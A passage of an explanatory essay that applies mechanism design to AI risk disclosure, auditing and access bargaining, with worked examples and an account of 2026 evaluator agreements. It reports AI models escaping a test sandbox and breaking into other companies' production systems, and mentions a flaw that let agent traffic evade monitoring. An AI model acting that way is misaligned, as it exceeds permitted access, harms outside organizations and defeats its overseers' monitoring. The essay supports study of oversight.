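# Private information about AI risks: what disclosure and audit rules can achieve

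## What developers and outside evaluators each know about a model's risks

Companies that build advanced AI models decide when to release them and hold most of the information about whether a release is safe. Outside evaluators examine some of the models and learn things of their own. Governments have begun to write rules for these releases but see little of what either group knows. Economists call what one party knows and others do not *private information*. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for people who have such information and may gain by hiding or distorting it. It goes back to work by Leonid Hurwicz in 1960, and he shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for laying its foundations. Its results are relevant to disclosure and audit rules for AI because those rules work only if people report things they would sometimes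 rather keep to themselves.

### The parties

The developer is the company that builds a model and profits from its release. The evaluator is an outside body that tests the model or examines the developer's practices. It is usually called an auditor when its job is to check claims or compliance. The regulator is a simplification that stands for whoever sets the rules and decides on release on the public's behalf. It can't see the private information that the developer and the evaluator each hold.

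In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Frontier models are general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under this definition, a group that tests a chatbot through the access any customer has is an evaluator but not an auditor. Most evaluators had only that access in December 2025, and the few with privileged access usually worked under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues held that auditing in their sense was not yet an established practice, though they counted one review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels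 of assurance.

### What the developer knows

A developer knows what data went into a model, how much computing power its training took and how the model works inside. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company keeps some safety-relevant information from the public because malicious actors could use part of it and because part of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial secrecy also limits what evaluators can see. A person familiar with talks between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries the Reuters story, reports that even the METR staff with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors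 cannot see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material.

Many of the events that reveal a model's risks happen before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models being tested internally in July 2026 escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face could report that incident, but a near-miss with no outside victim is recorded only in the developer's own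 logs. Developers can also overlook incidents that do have victims. Anthropic has reported that models in its own cybersecurity tests gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organizations, and that it did not notice at first.

Elicitation is harder for outsiders to see than an incident. It is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities, through better prompts, added tools, further training or more attempts. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers stopped trying too soon. The developer knows which is true, but readers of the published score usually do not, because public information, as Brundage and colleagues note, rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

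The developer also knows what delay costs it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). OpenAI is far better placed than anyone else to say how great the cost was, but a company in its position would have reason to choose the figure with care, because any developer asking for a shorter evaluation gains by overstating the cost of waiting.

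Regulators learn mostly what developers choose or are required to report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared European, Californian and New York rules with a proposed federal bill, and concluded that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them. California's SB 53 calls for regular confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but not the underlying evaluation data. New York's RAISE Act is similar and adds a register of developers, but not of their internal systems. The EU's rules require detailed model reports once a model goes on the market. The federal bill would let officials request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would already have to know which company to ask.

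### What the evaluator knows

An evaluator knows its methods and findings, and it usually has the best idea of its tests' power, which is the probability that a test detects a dangerous ability when the model has it. Suppose one model in five has such an ability and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test has a power of 90 percent, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If the test catches only a third of cases, a clean result still leaves a chance of about 14 percent. The evaluator could report both results in the same words, saying that it found no evidence of the ability.

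METR and the research organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating how the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved. They could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR reported these limits. Otherwise, readers could not have known how far to discount the findings.

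An evaluator sometimes finds flaws in a developer's systems that the developer did not know about. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. One flaw they found was that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, so that monitoring would probably miss it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR therefore needed Anthropic's knowledge to find the flaw, but Anthropic did not know about it until METR reported it.

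Evaluators also bring knowledge from one company to the next. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. None of these companies has the same access to the others. Brundage and colleagues consider this cross-company knowledge one of the main attractions of auditing, because an auditor who works with several companies can notice patterns that no single company could. Because a developer lacks that knowledge, it cannot fully reconstruct the comparison behind an evaluator's verdict.

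In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. It opened its systems to METR on such terms in October 2026. OpenAI signed with four assessors in November, on terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers weaker than its chief executive had pledged. More access reduces the developer's private information about systems and incidents. Outsiders learn much less about the burden of delay, which only the developer bears, and the developer learns nothing about an evaluator's private doubts over the evaluator's own tests.

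### A release decision with two signals

A small numerical example shows the losses that private information can cause. A developer has a finished model that earns it 10 if released and nothing if held back. Release may also harm other people. The developer and the evaluator have each examined the model in their own way, and each has received a signal that is equally likely to be good or bad. The two signals are independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple and prevents anyone from using one to check the other, although two real examinations of the same model would normally agree more often than chance. The expected harm to others is 2 if both signals are good, and each bad signal adds 6.

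| Developer's signal | Evaluator's signal | Probability | Gain to developer | Harm to others | Total if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| good | bad | 1/4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| bad | good | 1/4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| bad | bad | 1/4 | 10 | 14 | −4 |

If everyone could see both signals, the best rule would be to release the model unless both were bad. A model held back has a value of zero, so the average value of this rule is (8 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 3. Releasing every model has an average value of (8 + 2 + 2 − 4) / 4 = 2.

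A regulator who sees only the evaluator's signal would allow release only when that signal is good. After a good signal, the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 8, so it averages 5 and release is worth 10 − 5 = 5. After a bad signal, the harm is equally likely to be 8 or 14, so it averages 11 and release is worth 10 − 11 = −1. The signal is good half the time, so this policy is worth 5 / 2 = 2.5 on average.

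The regulator needs the developer's signal to get from 2.5 to 3, but it can't learn that signal just by asking if the developer bears none of the harm. Suppose the regulator announces that it will release the model unless both parties report a bad signal. A developer that admits to a bad signal gets a release only if the evaluator's signal is good, which is worth 10 / 2 = 5 on average. If it claims a good signal instead, it is certain to get a release, worth 10. Developers with good signals also report them as good, so every developer makes the same claim and the claim carries no information. A regulator that believes it releases every model, for a value of 2, which is less than the 2.5 it would get without asking. The example is extreme, since real developers bear some of the harm they cause, as OpenAI's costs after the Hugging Face incident show.

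### Terms from mechanism design

A party's *type* is a full description of its private information. The developer in the example has two possible types, one with a good signal and one with a bad signal. A real developer's type would also include what a month's delay costs it. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the parties' reports into a decision and payments, although the payments may be zero. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the idea to Hurwicz, who described a system where participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. "Release unless both report a bad signal" is a mechanism, and so is a statute that fines companies for late incident reports.

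A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is each party's best choice. The rule just described is not, because a developer with a bad signal gains 5 by lying. A rule that ignores the developer's report is trivially incentive compatible. Hurwicz required truthful reporting to be the best choice whatever the others do, but much of the later literature requires only that it be best on average, given each party's beliefs about the others.

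The *revelation principle* makes the search for good mechanisms manageable. An incentive-compatible mechanism in which the parties simply report their types can produce any outcome they would reach in equilibrium under any other mechanism. (In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.) Suppose a law lets developers file either a long or a short risk statement, and in equilibrium those with good signals file the long one and those with bad signals file the short one. Now suppose a clerk asks each developer for its signal and files the form that a developer with that signal would have filed. Lying to the clerk would only get a developer the other form, which it was already free to file and chose not to. Each developer therefore tells the truth, and the result is the same as before.

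The principle is mostly useful for showing what rules cannot do. If no truthful rule of the clerk's kind can reach a goal, then no rule can, however elaborate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cautions that the principle does not rule out other, worse equilibria under the same rule. The clerk argument also assumes that a developer with a bad signal could have sent any message that a developer with a good signal sends, which is no longer true once messages contain evidence.

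A *participation constraint* requires that every party do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. If a developer loses 4 units of value by opening its systems to an evaluator and gains 3 in public trust, it will decline a voluntary scheme. A company might be willing to join before it trains a model but want to withdraw after seeing a bad signal about the model's risks. Law can change the comparison by making it less attractive to stay out, as Illinois does in SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year.

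*Budget balance* requires that payments among the parties add up to zero, with no outside subsidy. A fee of 3 from the developer to the evaluator meets this requirement, but a government grant of 3 to the evaluator does not. The requirement matters because some mechanisms induce honesty only by collecting money that no participant may get back. If participants get the surplus back, their reports start to affect their own refunds, which removes their reason to be honest.

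The *first-best* is the best outcome possible if all information were public, which is 3 in the example. The *second-best* is the best outcome any rule can reach given private information, and the *efficiency loss* is the gap between the two. Suppose the evaluator reports honestly and the regulator can neither pay nor fine the developer. The developer wants a release whatever its signal, so it will send whichever report makes release more likely. It tells the truth only if both reports give it the same chance of release. No rule that meets this condition does better than following the evaluator, so the second-best is 2.5 and the loss is 0.5. The entire loss comes from models that the developer correctly thinks are good but the evaluator marks as bad. These make up a quarter of all cases and are worth 2 each, but the regulator blocks them because it has no reason to believe the developer.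 The second-best can change if the regulator can use payments.

Values are *private* when each party's information matters only to its own payoff, and *interdependent* when one party's information changes what a decision is worth to others. The cost of delay is nearly private, since it mainly affects the developer. The developer's bad signal is interdependent, because it raises other people's expected harm by 6. Most of the difficulty in applying the theory to AI risk comes from interdependent values. A developer who hides a bad signal misleads everyone else about the harm they face, whereas an ordinary buyer who understates what a painting is worth to him does not mislead the seller about her own interests.

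"We tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities" is an *unverifiable claim*, because a developer can say it whether or not it is true. The complete log of the test runs would be *hard evidence*, which a party can show and others can check but nobody can forge. A party can still withhold hard evidence or show only some of it. METR and Redwood Research asked OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts because the first batch had limitations. Whether a document is a claim or evidence can depend on the level of access. For example, a summary of evaluation results is a claim until someone may inspect the data behind it. Brundage and colleagues base their levels of assurance on roughly this distinction. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically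 and organizationally feasible.

*Limited liability* is a cap on what a party can be made to pay. A developer with assets of 6 that causes a harm of 14 can pay at most 6, and it will plan with that limit in mind.

### What "efficient" counts, and harms that resist counting

An efficient decision makes the sum of everyone's gains and losses as large as possible, regardless of who gains and who loses, and counts even people who have never heard of the model. When exactly one signal is bad, the first-best rule is to release the model, even though the developer gains 10 and other people lose 8. This counts as a net gain of 2 even if nobody compensates the people who lose. Economists also use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency, which an outcome meets if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If compensation is impossible, both releasing the model and holding it back meet this standard,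 so it doesn't help the regulator choose between them. The example leaves out the cost of the evaluation and any benefit to users beyond what they pay the developer, both of which would have to be included when applying it to a real release.

Adding up gains and losses requires a common unit. Money works tolerably well for a stolen database or a week's outage. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover harms such as the use of models to develop biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. Insurers find frontier AI risks hard to cover because the risks are new, poorly characterized and potentially catastrophic, and some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. Their reluctance partly reflects missing data, some of which audits could supply. But many people hold that no amount of ordinary profit makes up for some losses, especially irreversible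 ones, and even perfect data would not remove that objection. If they are right, it is a mistake to put 14, or any larger number, in the last row of the table.

Much of the analysis withstands this objection, because it still holds if the harm in the last row is any number above 12 instead of 14. The first-best rule stays the same and still yields 3, and following the evaluator alone still yields 2.5, because neither rule ever releases a model with two bad signals. The regulator only needs to know that the harm in the last row is large enough to rule out release there and whenever the evaluator's signal is bad. The developer still gains 5 by falsely claiming a good signal, since that figure does not include harm to others. The value of releasing everything does change, dropping from 2 to −244.5 if the harm in the last row is 1,000.

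A regulator can also choose a goal other than the sum. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents mechanism design as a search for the best rule under a given goal, such as a seller's profit or social welfare, and the clerk argument holds whichever goal is chosen. Suppose the regulator wants to release as many models as it can without ever releasing one with two bad signals. With honest reports, it can release three models in four. If it cannot make the developer's report believable, it must refuse whenever the evaluator's signal is bad, and it can release only two in four. The regulator can measure the loss from private information by the share of models that are acceptable but held back, which here is one in four.

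The objection is more serious when every available rule lets some catastrophic models through. A rule that lets through one such model in a thousand may allow many more harmless ones than a rule that lets through one in a million, and a regulator who refuses to weigh the two kinds of outcome against each other cannot say which rule is better. Fines and liability raise a similar problem, because they make a developer treat the harm as its own only if someone puts a monetary value on the harm and the developer can pay it.

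## Bargaining over access when both sides have private information

Unless the law requires access, a developer decides whether to open its systems to outsiders. Light access is easy to grant. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) since GPT-4. Deep access, which extends to code, training records, internal logs and staff, is a greater burden on the developer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, accepts in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, are a valuable first check before deployment, but argues that evaluations for hidden behaviour such as deception need deeper access.

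Only the developer knows how much it would lose to leaks, delay and staff time by granting deep access, and only the evaluator, or whoever funds it, knows how much the test is worth to it. If they bargain over a price, the developer gains by overstating its losses and the evaluator gains by understating the test's value. They may therefore fail to agree on a test that both would have accepted if they had given honest figures.

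### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of a good. Here the developer is the seller, the good is access, *c* is what access costs the developer and *v* is what the test is worth to the evaluator. The efficient rule is to run the test whenever *v* is greater than *c*. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can achieve this if four conditions hold:

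- Values are private and independent. Knowing the cost does not help to predict the value.
- The ranges overlap. Every cost and every value within its range is possible, and nobody can tell in advance which of the two will be larger.
- Participation is voluntary. Each side already knows its own cost or value when it decides whether to take part.
- The budget balances. No outsider covers a shortfall, even on average.

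Because of the revelation principle, the result covers haggling, sealed bids, arbitration and any other procedure the two sides might invent.

The first condition fits deep access only roughly. A developer that has seen something alarming in its logs may dread an evaluation more, and evaluating its model is also worth more to everyone else. But the theorem shows that bargaining can fail even when nobody is hiding a danger and the only private information is one side's cost and the other's budget.

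### Why honest reporting costs more than it brings in

The proof starts from a payment scheme in which neither side can gain by misreporting. The evaluator reports how much it values access, the developer reports its cost of granting it, and access goes ahead if the reported value exceeds the reported cost. The evaluator then pays the developer's reported cost, while the developer receives the evaluator's reported value. An evaluator with a value of 0.7 that faces a reported cost of 0.5 pays 0.5 whether it reports 0.6 or 0.9. If it reported 0.4, it would lose a test it wanted. If the reported cost were 0.8, the evaluator could get the test only by exaggerating, and it would then pay more than the test is worth to it. The same reasoning applies to the developer.

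Whoever runs the scheme collects 0.5 and pays out 0.7, leaving a shortfall of 0.2. When costs and values both range from 0 to 1, the shortfall is always *v* − *c*, the entire gain from the test.

No other honest scheme can avoid this shortfall. Suppose one evaluator values access at 0.60 and another at 0.61. The second could copy the first's report and earn 0.01 more each time it got access, so an honest scheme must leave it better off than the first by about 0.01 times its chance of access. The same holds at every step up the range, so how an evaluator's average gain rises with its value depends only on which tests take place. Two honest schemes that run the same tests can therefore differ only by a flat sum that every evaluator, or every developer, pays or receives. A flat charge to cover the shortfall would drive out the evaluator with the lowest value or the developer with the highest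 cost, because they gain nothing from the scheme even without the charge.

### A worked example

Suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the unit is $10 million, a cost of 0.4 means $4 million. If all information were public, the parties would run the test whenever the value exceeded the cost, which happens in half of all cases. The gain, value minus cost, would average 1/3 in those cases and 1/6 overall.

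Under the efficient rule, an evaluator with value *v* gets access with probability *v*. Integrating this probability from 0 to *v* gives the evaluator's expected gain, *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 across all evaluators. A developer with cost *c* grants access with probability 1 − *c* and has an expected gain of (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. For both sides to report honestly, their expected gains must therefore total 1/3, but the tests create an expected surplus of only 1/6. Full efficiency needs an expected outside subsidy of 1/6 to cover the difference.

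Without a subsidy, the best rule runs the test only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. It drops the tests with the smallest gains, which reduces what the parties must receive to report honestly. The average gain under this rule is 9/64, or about 84 percent of the first-best. The number of tests falls further, from 50 percent of cases to about 28 percent, so 44 percent of the tests worth running do not take place.

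A simple procedure can reach this second-best. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) analysed sealed bids in which the two sides trade at the midpoint of their bids if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the developer asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4, and the evaluator offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12, where 1 stands for $10 million. Suppose access would cost the developer $4 million and is worth $6 million to the evaluator. The developer asks for about $5.17 million and the evaluator offers about $4.83 million, so they do not trade and forgo a joint gain of $2 million. Both bids are reasonable, because asking for less or offering more would give away too much in cases where they would have traded anyway.

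### Dropping one assumption at a time

Full efficiency becomes possible if a law compels both sides to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet (1979) designed a mechanism in which each party pays for the average effect that its own report has on the other. In the uniform example, one version has the evaluator pay the developer 1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2, whether or not the test goes ahead. If the evaluator raises its reported value from *r* by a small amount *e*, its chance of access rises by *e*, which is worth *v* × *e* to it, and its payment rises by *r* × *e*. It therefore does best when *r* equals *v*, its true value. The developer's calculation is similar. All the money passes between the two, so the budget balances.

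Under this arrangement, evaluators with values below about 0.41 and developers with costs above about 0.59 do worse on average than if they had stayed out, by up to 1/12. The law would therefore have to bind the evaluator or its funder as well as the developer. The regulator would also need to know how likely each cost and value is, which would be difficult because embedded assessments are so new.

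Compelling access does little good without the payments. If a law orders the developer to allow every test, the average gain in this example is zero, because the cost is as likely to exceed the value as to fall below it. A requirement to retain an auditor, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, ensures that some audit takes place, but the parties still have to bargain over its depth unless the law fixes that too.

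Another option is to give up budget balance and use a public subsidy. In the uniform example, a grant of 1/12 to each side, or 1/6 in total, makes everyone willing to join the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism. But this improves on the best unsubsidized rule by only 1/6 − 9/64, or about 0.026. If raising public money wastes more than about 16 cents per dollar, the full subsidy costs more than it gains, although a smaller one may still be worthwhile. The government would also pay the grants whether or not a test followed, which might be hard to defend to taxpayers.

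The problem disappears when everyone already knows that access is worth more than it costs. If costs lie between 0 and 0.4 and values between 0.6 and 1, every possible developer and evaluator would accept a fixed price of 0.5, and nobody needs to report anything. A fixed price is certain to work only if the highest possible cost is below the lowest possible value. Apollo Research argued in a September 2026 post that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That argument may persuade some people that deep access is worth far more than any plausible cost, but a developer can always say that a leaked training method would cost it billions.

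The parties can also sign before they know their own costs and values. Each side expects to gain 1/12 from the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism, so both would accept it at that stage. A developer could commit to access before a training run, when it does not yet know whether the results will be awkward or the schedule tight. The commitment must be binding, because developers whose costs turn out to be high will want to withdraw. METR designed its early 2026 risk assessment as a periodic exercise not tied to releases, so the parties can settle the terms of a later round before anyone knows what the next models will be like.

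Finally, whether bargaining can reach the efficient outcome may depend on who holds the rights at the start. In the theorem, the developer begins with complete control over access. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that joint owners can transfer what they own to whoever values it most, without a subsidy or compulsion, if their initial shares are not too unequal. For access, a law might entitle the evaluator to examine half of a developer's training runs, chosen at random. The evaluator could then buy access to the rest, or the developer could buy back the evaluator's right. A developer that overstates its cost gets a higher price if it ends up selling access but pays more if it ends up buying the right back, so the gain and loss from overstating largely cancel out. In the uniform example, full efficiency is possible whenever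 the evaluator's initial right covers between about 21 and 79 percent of access.

Letting one side buy out the other's rights works well for business partners, who care only about their own stakes. But an evaluator that sold its right to inspect a model would be taking money to leave it unexamined, and the people at risk from the model would have no part in the sale.

### Making access cheaper

Another approach is to reduce the burden of access so that its exact size matters less. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company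 devices that never left the premises. They still found several new vulnerabilities.

Controls like these are meant to prevent leaks. CNA also reports that AI companies worry about evaluators' staff taking proprietary information to rivals. Experience at several companies helps make an evaluator useful, but it also adds to this worry. A developer can go further and have the evaluator submit code that runs inside the developer's systems and returns only the results. Charnock and colleagues count stronger security controls among the advantages of embedded assessments, since outsiders on the premises can see sensitive material without the developer sending it anywhere.

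In the uniform example, suppose that better controls halve every possible cost, so that costs lie between 0 and 0.5. Under the best voluntary rule, the parties now run the test if its value exceeds its cost by at least about 0.21, and the average gain is about 0.27. At the old costs, they could have gained only 0.167 on average even without private information, so halving the costs helps more here than removing all private information would.

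The calculation assumes that the controls don't change the value of the test. An escort may make staff less willing to talk, and an evaluator that can only submit code may not know what to look for. Controls against leaks also don't reduce the time the developer's engineers spend on the test or the embarrassment of a bad result.

### The OpenAI agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Ten days later, Constantin reported that the company had promised outside assessment during training but had not named a partner or set terms of access (*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026).

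GovAI, a research organization, had published the paper by Charnock and colleagues the day before. The paper identifies seven design questions that an embedded assessment has to settle: its scope, how evaluators gather information, how long it lasts, when it takes place, the terms of engagement, what evaluators disclose, and how they escalate concerns. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions of those agents, and model alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalation. They present all this as a starting point.

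On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows how OpenAI described the four tasks, according to Mowshowitz and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the limits that the magazine Mother Jones found in the announcements.

| Evaluator | Task | Scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
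| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; assess monitoring, under a preliminary agreement | One training run in the first phase; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", which the announcement does not define; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

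Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can query checkpoints and examine monitoring records. That is substantial access, but METR had proposed more in October. It said that researchers running independent experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools.

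Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team is to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists what Apollo can access: relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning traces and rewards, and checkpoints it can query. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which OpenAI may redact.

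This is less access than an employee would normally have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, and Transluce said that its own access did not meet that standard. OpenAI's announcement offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", a weaker phrase than "employee-like". Mowshowitz points out that the announcement refers to OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls, but does not mention Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge. He also welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI was acting voluntarily.

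The agreements cover alignment and monitoring, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, but none of the four tasks is specifically about another area they recommend assessing, the security controls and permissions of internal agents. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, whereas Apollo's engagement lasts four months. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says longer engagements will follow.

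### The December dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the signing, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disputed the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was unhappy about what he saw as an "attempt to influence decision making" before the talks had finished (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

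Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an Arabic-language article, adds a reply from a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said that the part in question was the full training run of a frontier model. If so, "one part" may understate what Apollo can see. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a developer may train a model in several stages, each of which can be a large run.

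The kind of material OpenAI provided probably matters more than the size of the run, though. Two of Apollo's four claims concern tests designed to provoke subversion and the behaviour of models in internal use, and training records from one model cannot settle either. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit and was less than OpenAI had promised in its announcement. OpenAI may have meant to open the other material later, since Chen used the word "initial" and Apollo had planned to cover training incentives in its first report and the remaining claims in its second. But Meinke's words "full scope" suggest that Apollo had been told otherwise or had stopped expecting more. The published statements do not show which of them is right. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

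### What private information explains, and what it does not

Bargaining over access partly resembles the bargaining that Myerson and Satterthwaite described. OpenAI's permitted reasons for withholding material are mostly claims about the harm or burden of sharing it, which Apollo can't easily check. Nor can OpenAI easily check how much access Apollo needs to reach a credible verdict. Each has reason to exaggerate and to suspect the other of exaggerating.

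But OpenAI and METR had already learned a lot about the burdens of deep access in the summer pilot. Anthropic had also given METR access to its systems in October on terms closer to an employee's, so at least one similar company could bear those burdens. They may be heavier for OpenAI, because California sued it in the same week that ITPro covered the agreements, and a company in litigation may worry more about what outsiders write down. Still, uncertainty about these burdens is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the pledge and the agreements.

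The missing price seems more important. In the theorem, the evaluator can pay the developer for access. The terms that OpenAI and the evaluators have described include no such payment. The uniform example shows how much this matters:

| Arrangement | How often the test takes place | Average gain | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information public | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Best voluntary rule with payments | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
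| Developer names a price, take it or leave it | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Developer decides, no payments | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Evaluator decides, no payments | 100% | 0 | 0% |

In the third row, a developer with cost *c* does best by asking for (1 + *c*)/2, which is above its cost. Although the developer has all the bargaining power, the parties still achieve three-quarters of the possible gain, and the developer takes two-thirds of what they achieve. Without payments, a developer that gains nothing from a test always refuses it, even if its cost is tiny and everyone knows that.

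Developers gain something from giving outsiders access, such as public trust, goodwill from governments or a list of bugs to fix. Suppose access comes in four parts, each of which costs the developer 2 and is worth 5 to the public. The first part brings the developer 6 in trust and goodwill, the second 3, the third 1 and the fourth nothing. All four parts are worth opening, but the developer stops after two because the third would cost it 2 and bring it only 1. This happens even though neither side has private information. A funder could get the third part opened by paying the developer a little more than 1, and the fourth by paying a little more than 2. The developer here is rather like a company that invites in four respected evaluators and then limits what they can see.

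Bargaining power explains more of the December dispute, because it arose after the signing. The theorem concerns a good that both sides can describe in advance, but phrases such as "selected models" left much of the access to be defined later. By then Apollo had announced its team and its reports, and it could not get the same access elsewhere because only OpenAI controls OpenAI's systems. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*: once one party has committed itself, the other can press for better terms. Apollo's main leverage was that its agreement lets it describe the limits in public. Meinke's post did so, and Chen's complaint about influencing decisions suggests that OpenAI saw the post as a bargaining move. Settling the seven questions that Charnock and colleagues pose before the evaluators arrive would leave less to dispute.

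Introducing a price would raise a further difficulty, because most of the value of a safety test goes to people outside the negotiation. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1990) studied bargaining over projects that benefit many people at once, where each person knows only their own benefit and may refuse to contribute. Everyone is tempted to understate their benefit and let others pay. As the number of people grows, the chance that voluntary contributions will fund even a worthwhile project can fall towards zero. A charity or a government can pay for the public, but it then has to estimate what the test is worth to people who have no reliable way of telling it.

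## Getting developers to reveal risks that fall on others

The cost of access falls on the developer, but a bad signal about its model mostly concerns harm to other people. This makes it harder to get the developer to reveal the signal by offering money. A price separates people only if they value the same thing differently. At a price of 400, a collector who values a painting at 500 buys it and one who values it at 300 does not. But a developer that bears none of the harm gains as much from releasing a dangerous model as a safe one, so no price will lead it to release only the safe one.

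### Adding a share of liability

In the release example, the developer earns 10 from releasing the model, and the best rule is to release it unless both signals are bad. The regulator therefore needs the developer's signal only when the evaluator's is bad. Suppose the regulator charges a fee for release in those cases. Without liability, every developer would pay a fee of 9 and none would pay 11. At exactly 10, developers gain nothing from release, so the regulator would have to rely on those with bad signals choosing not to release.

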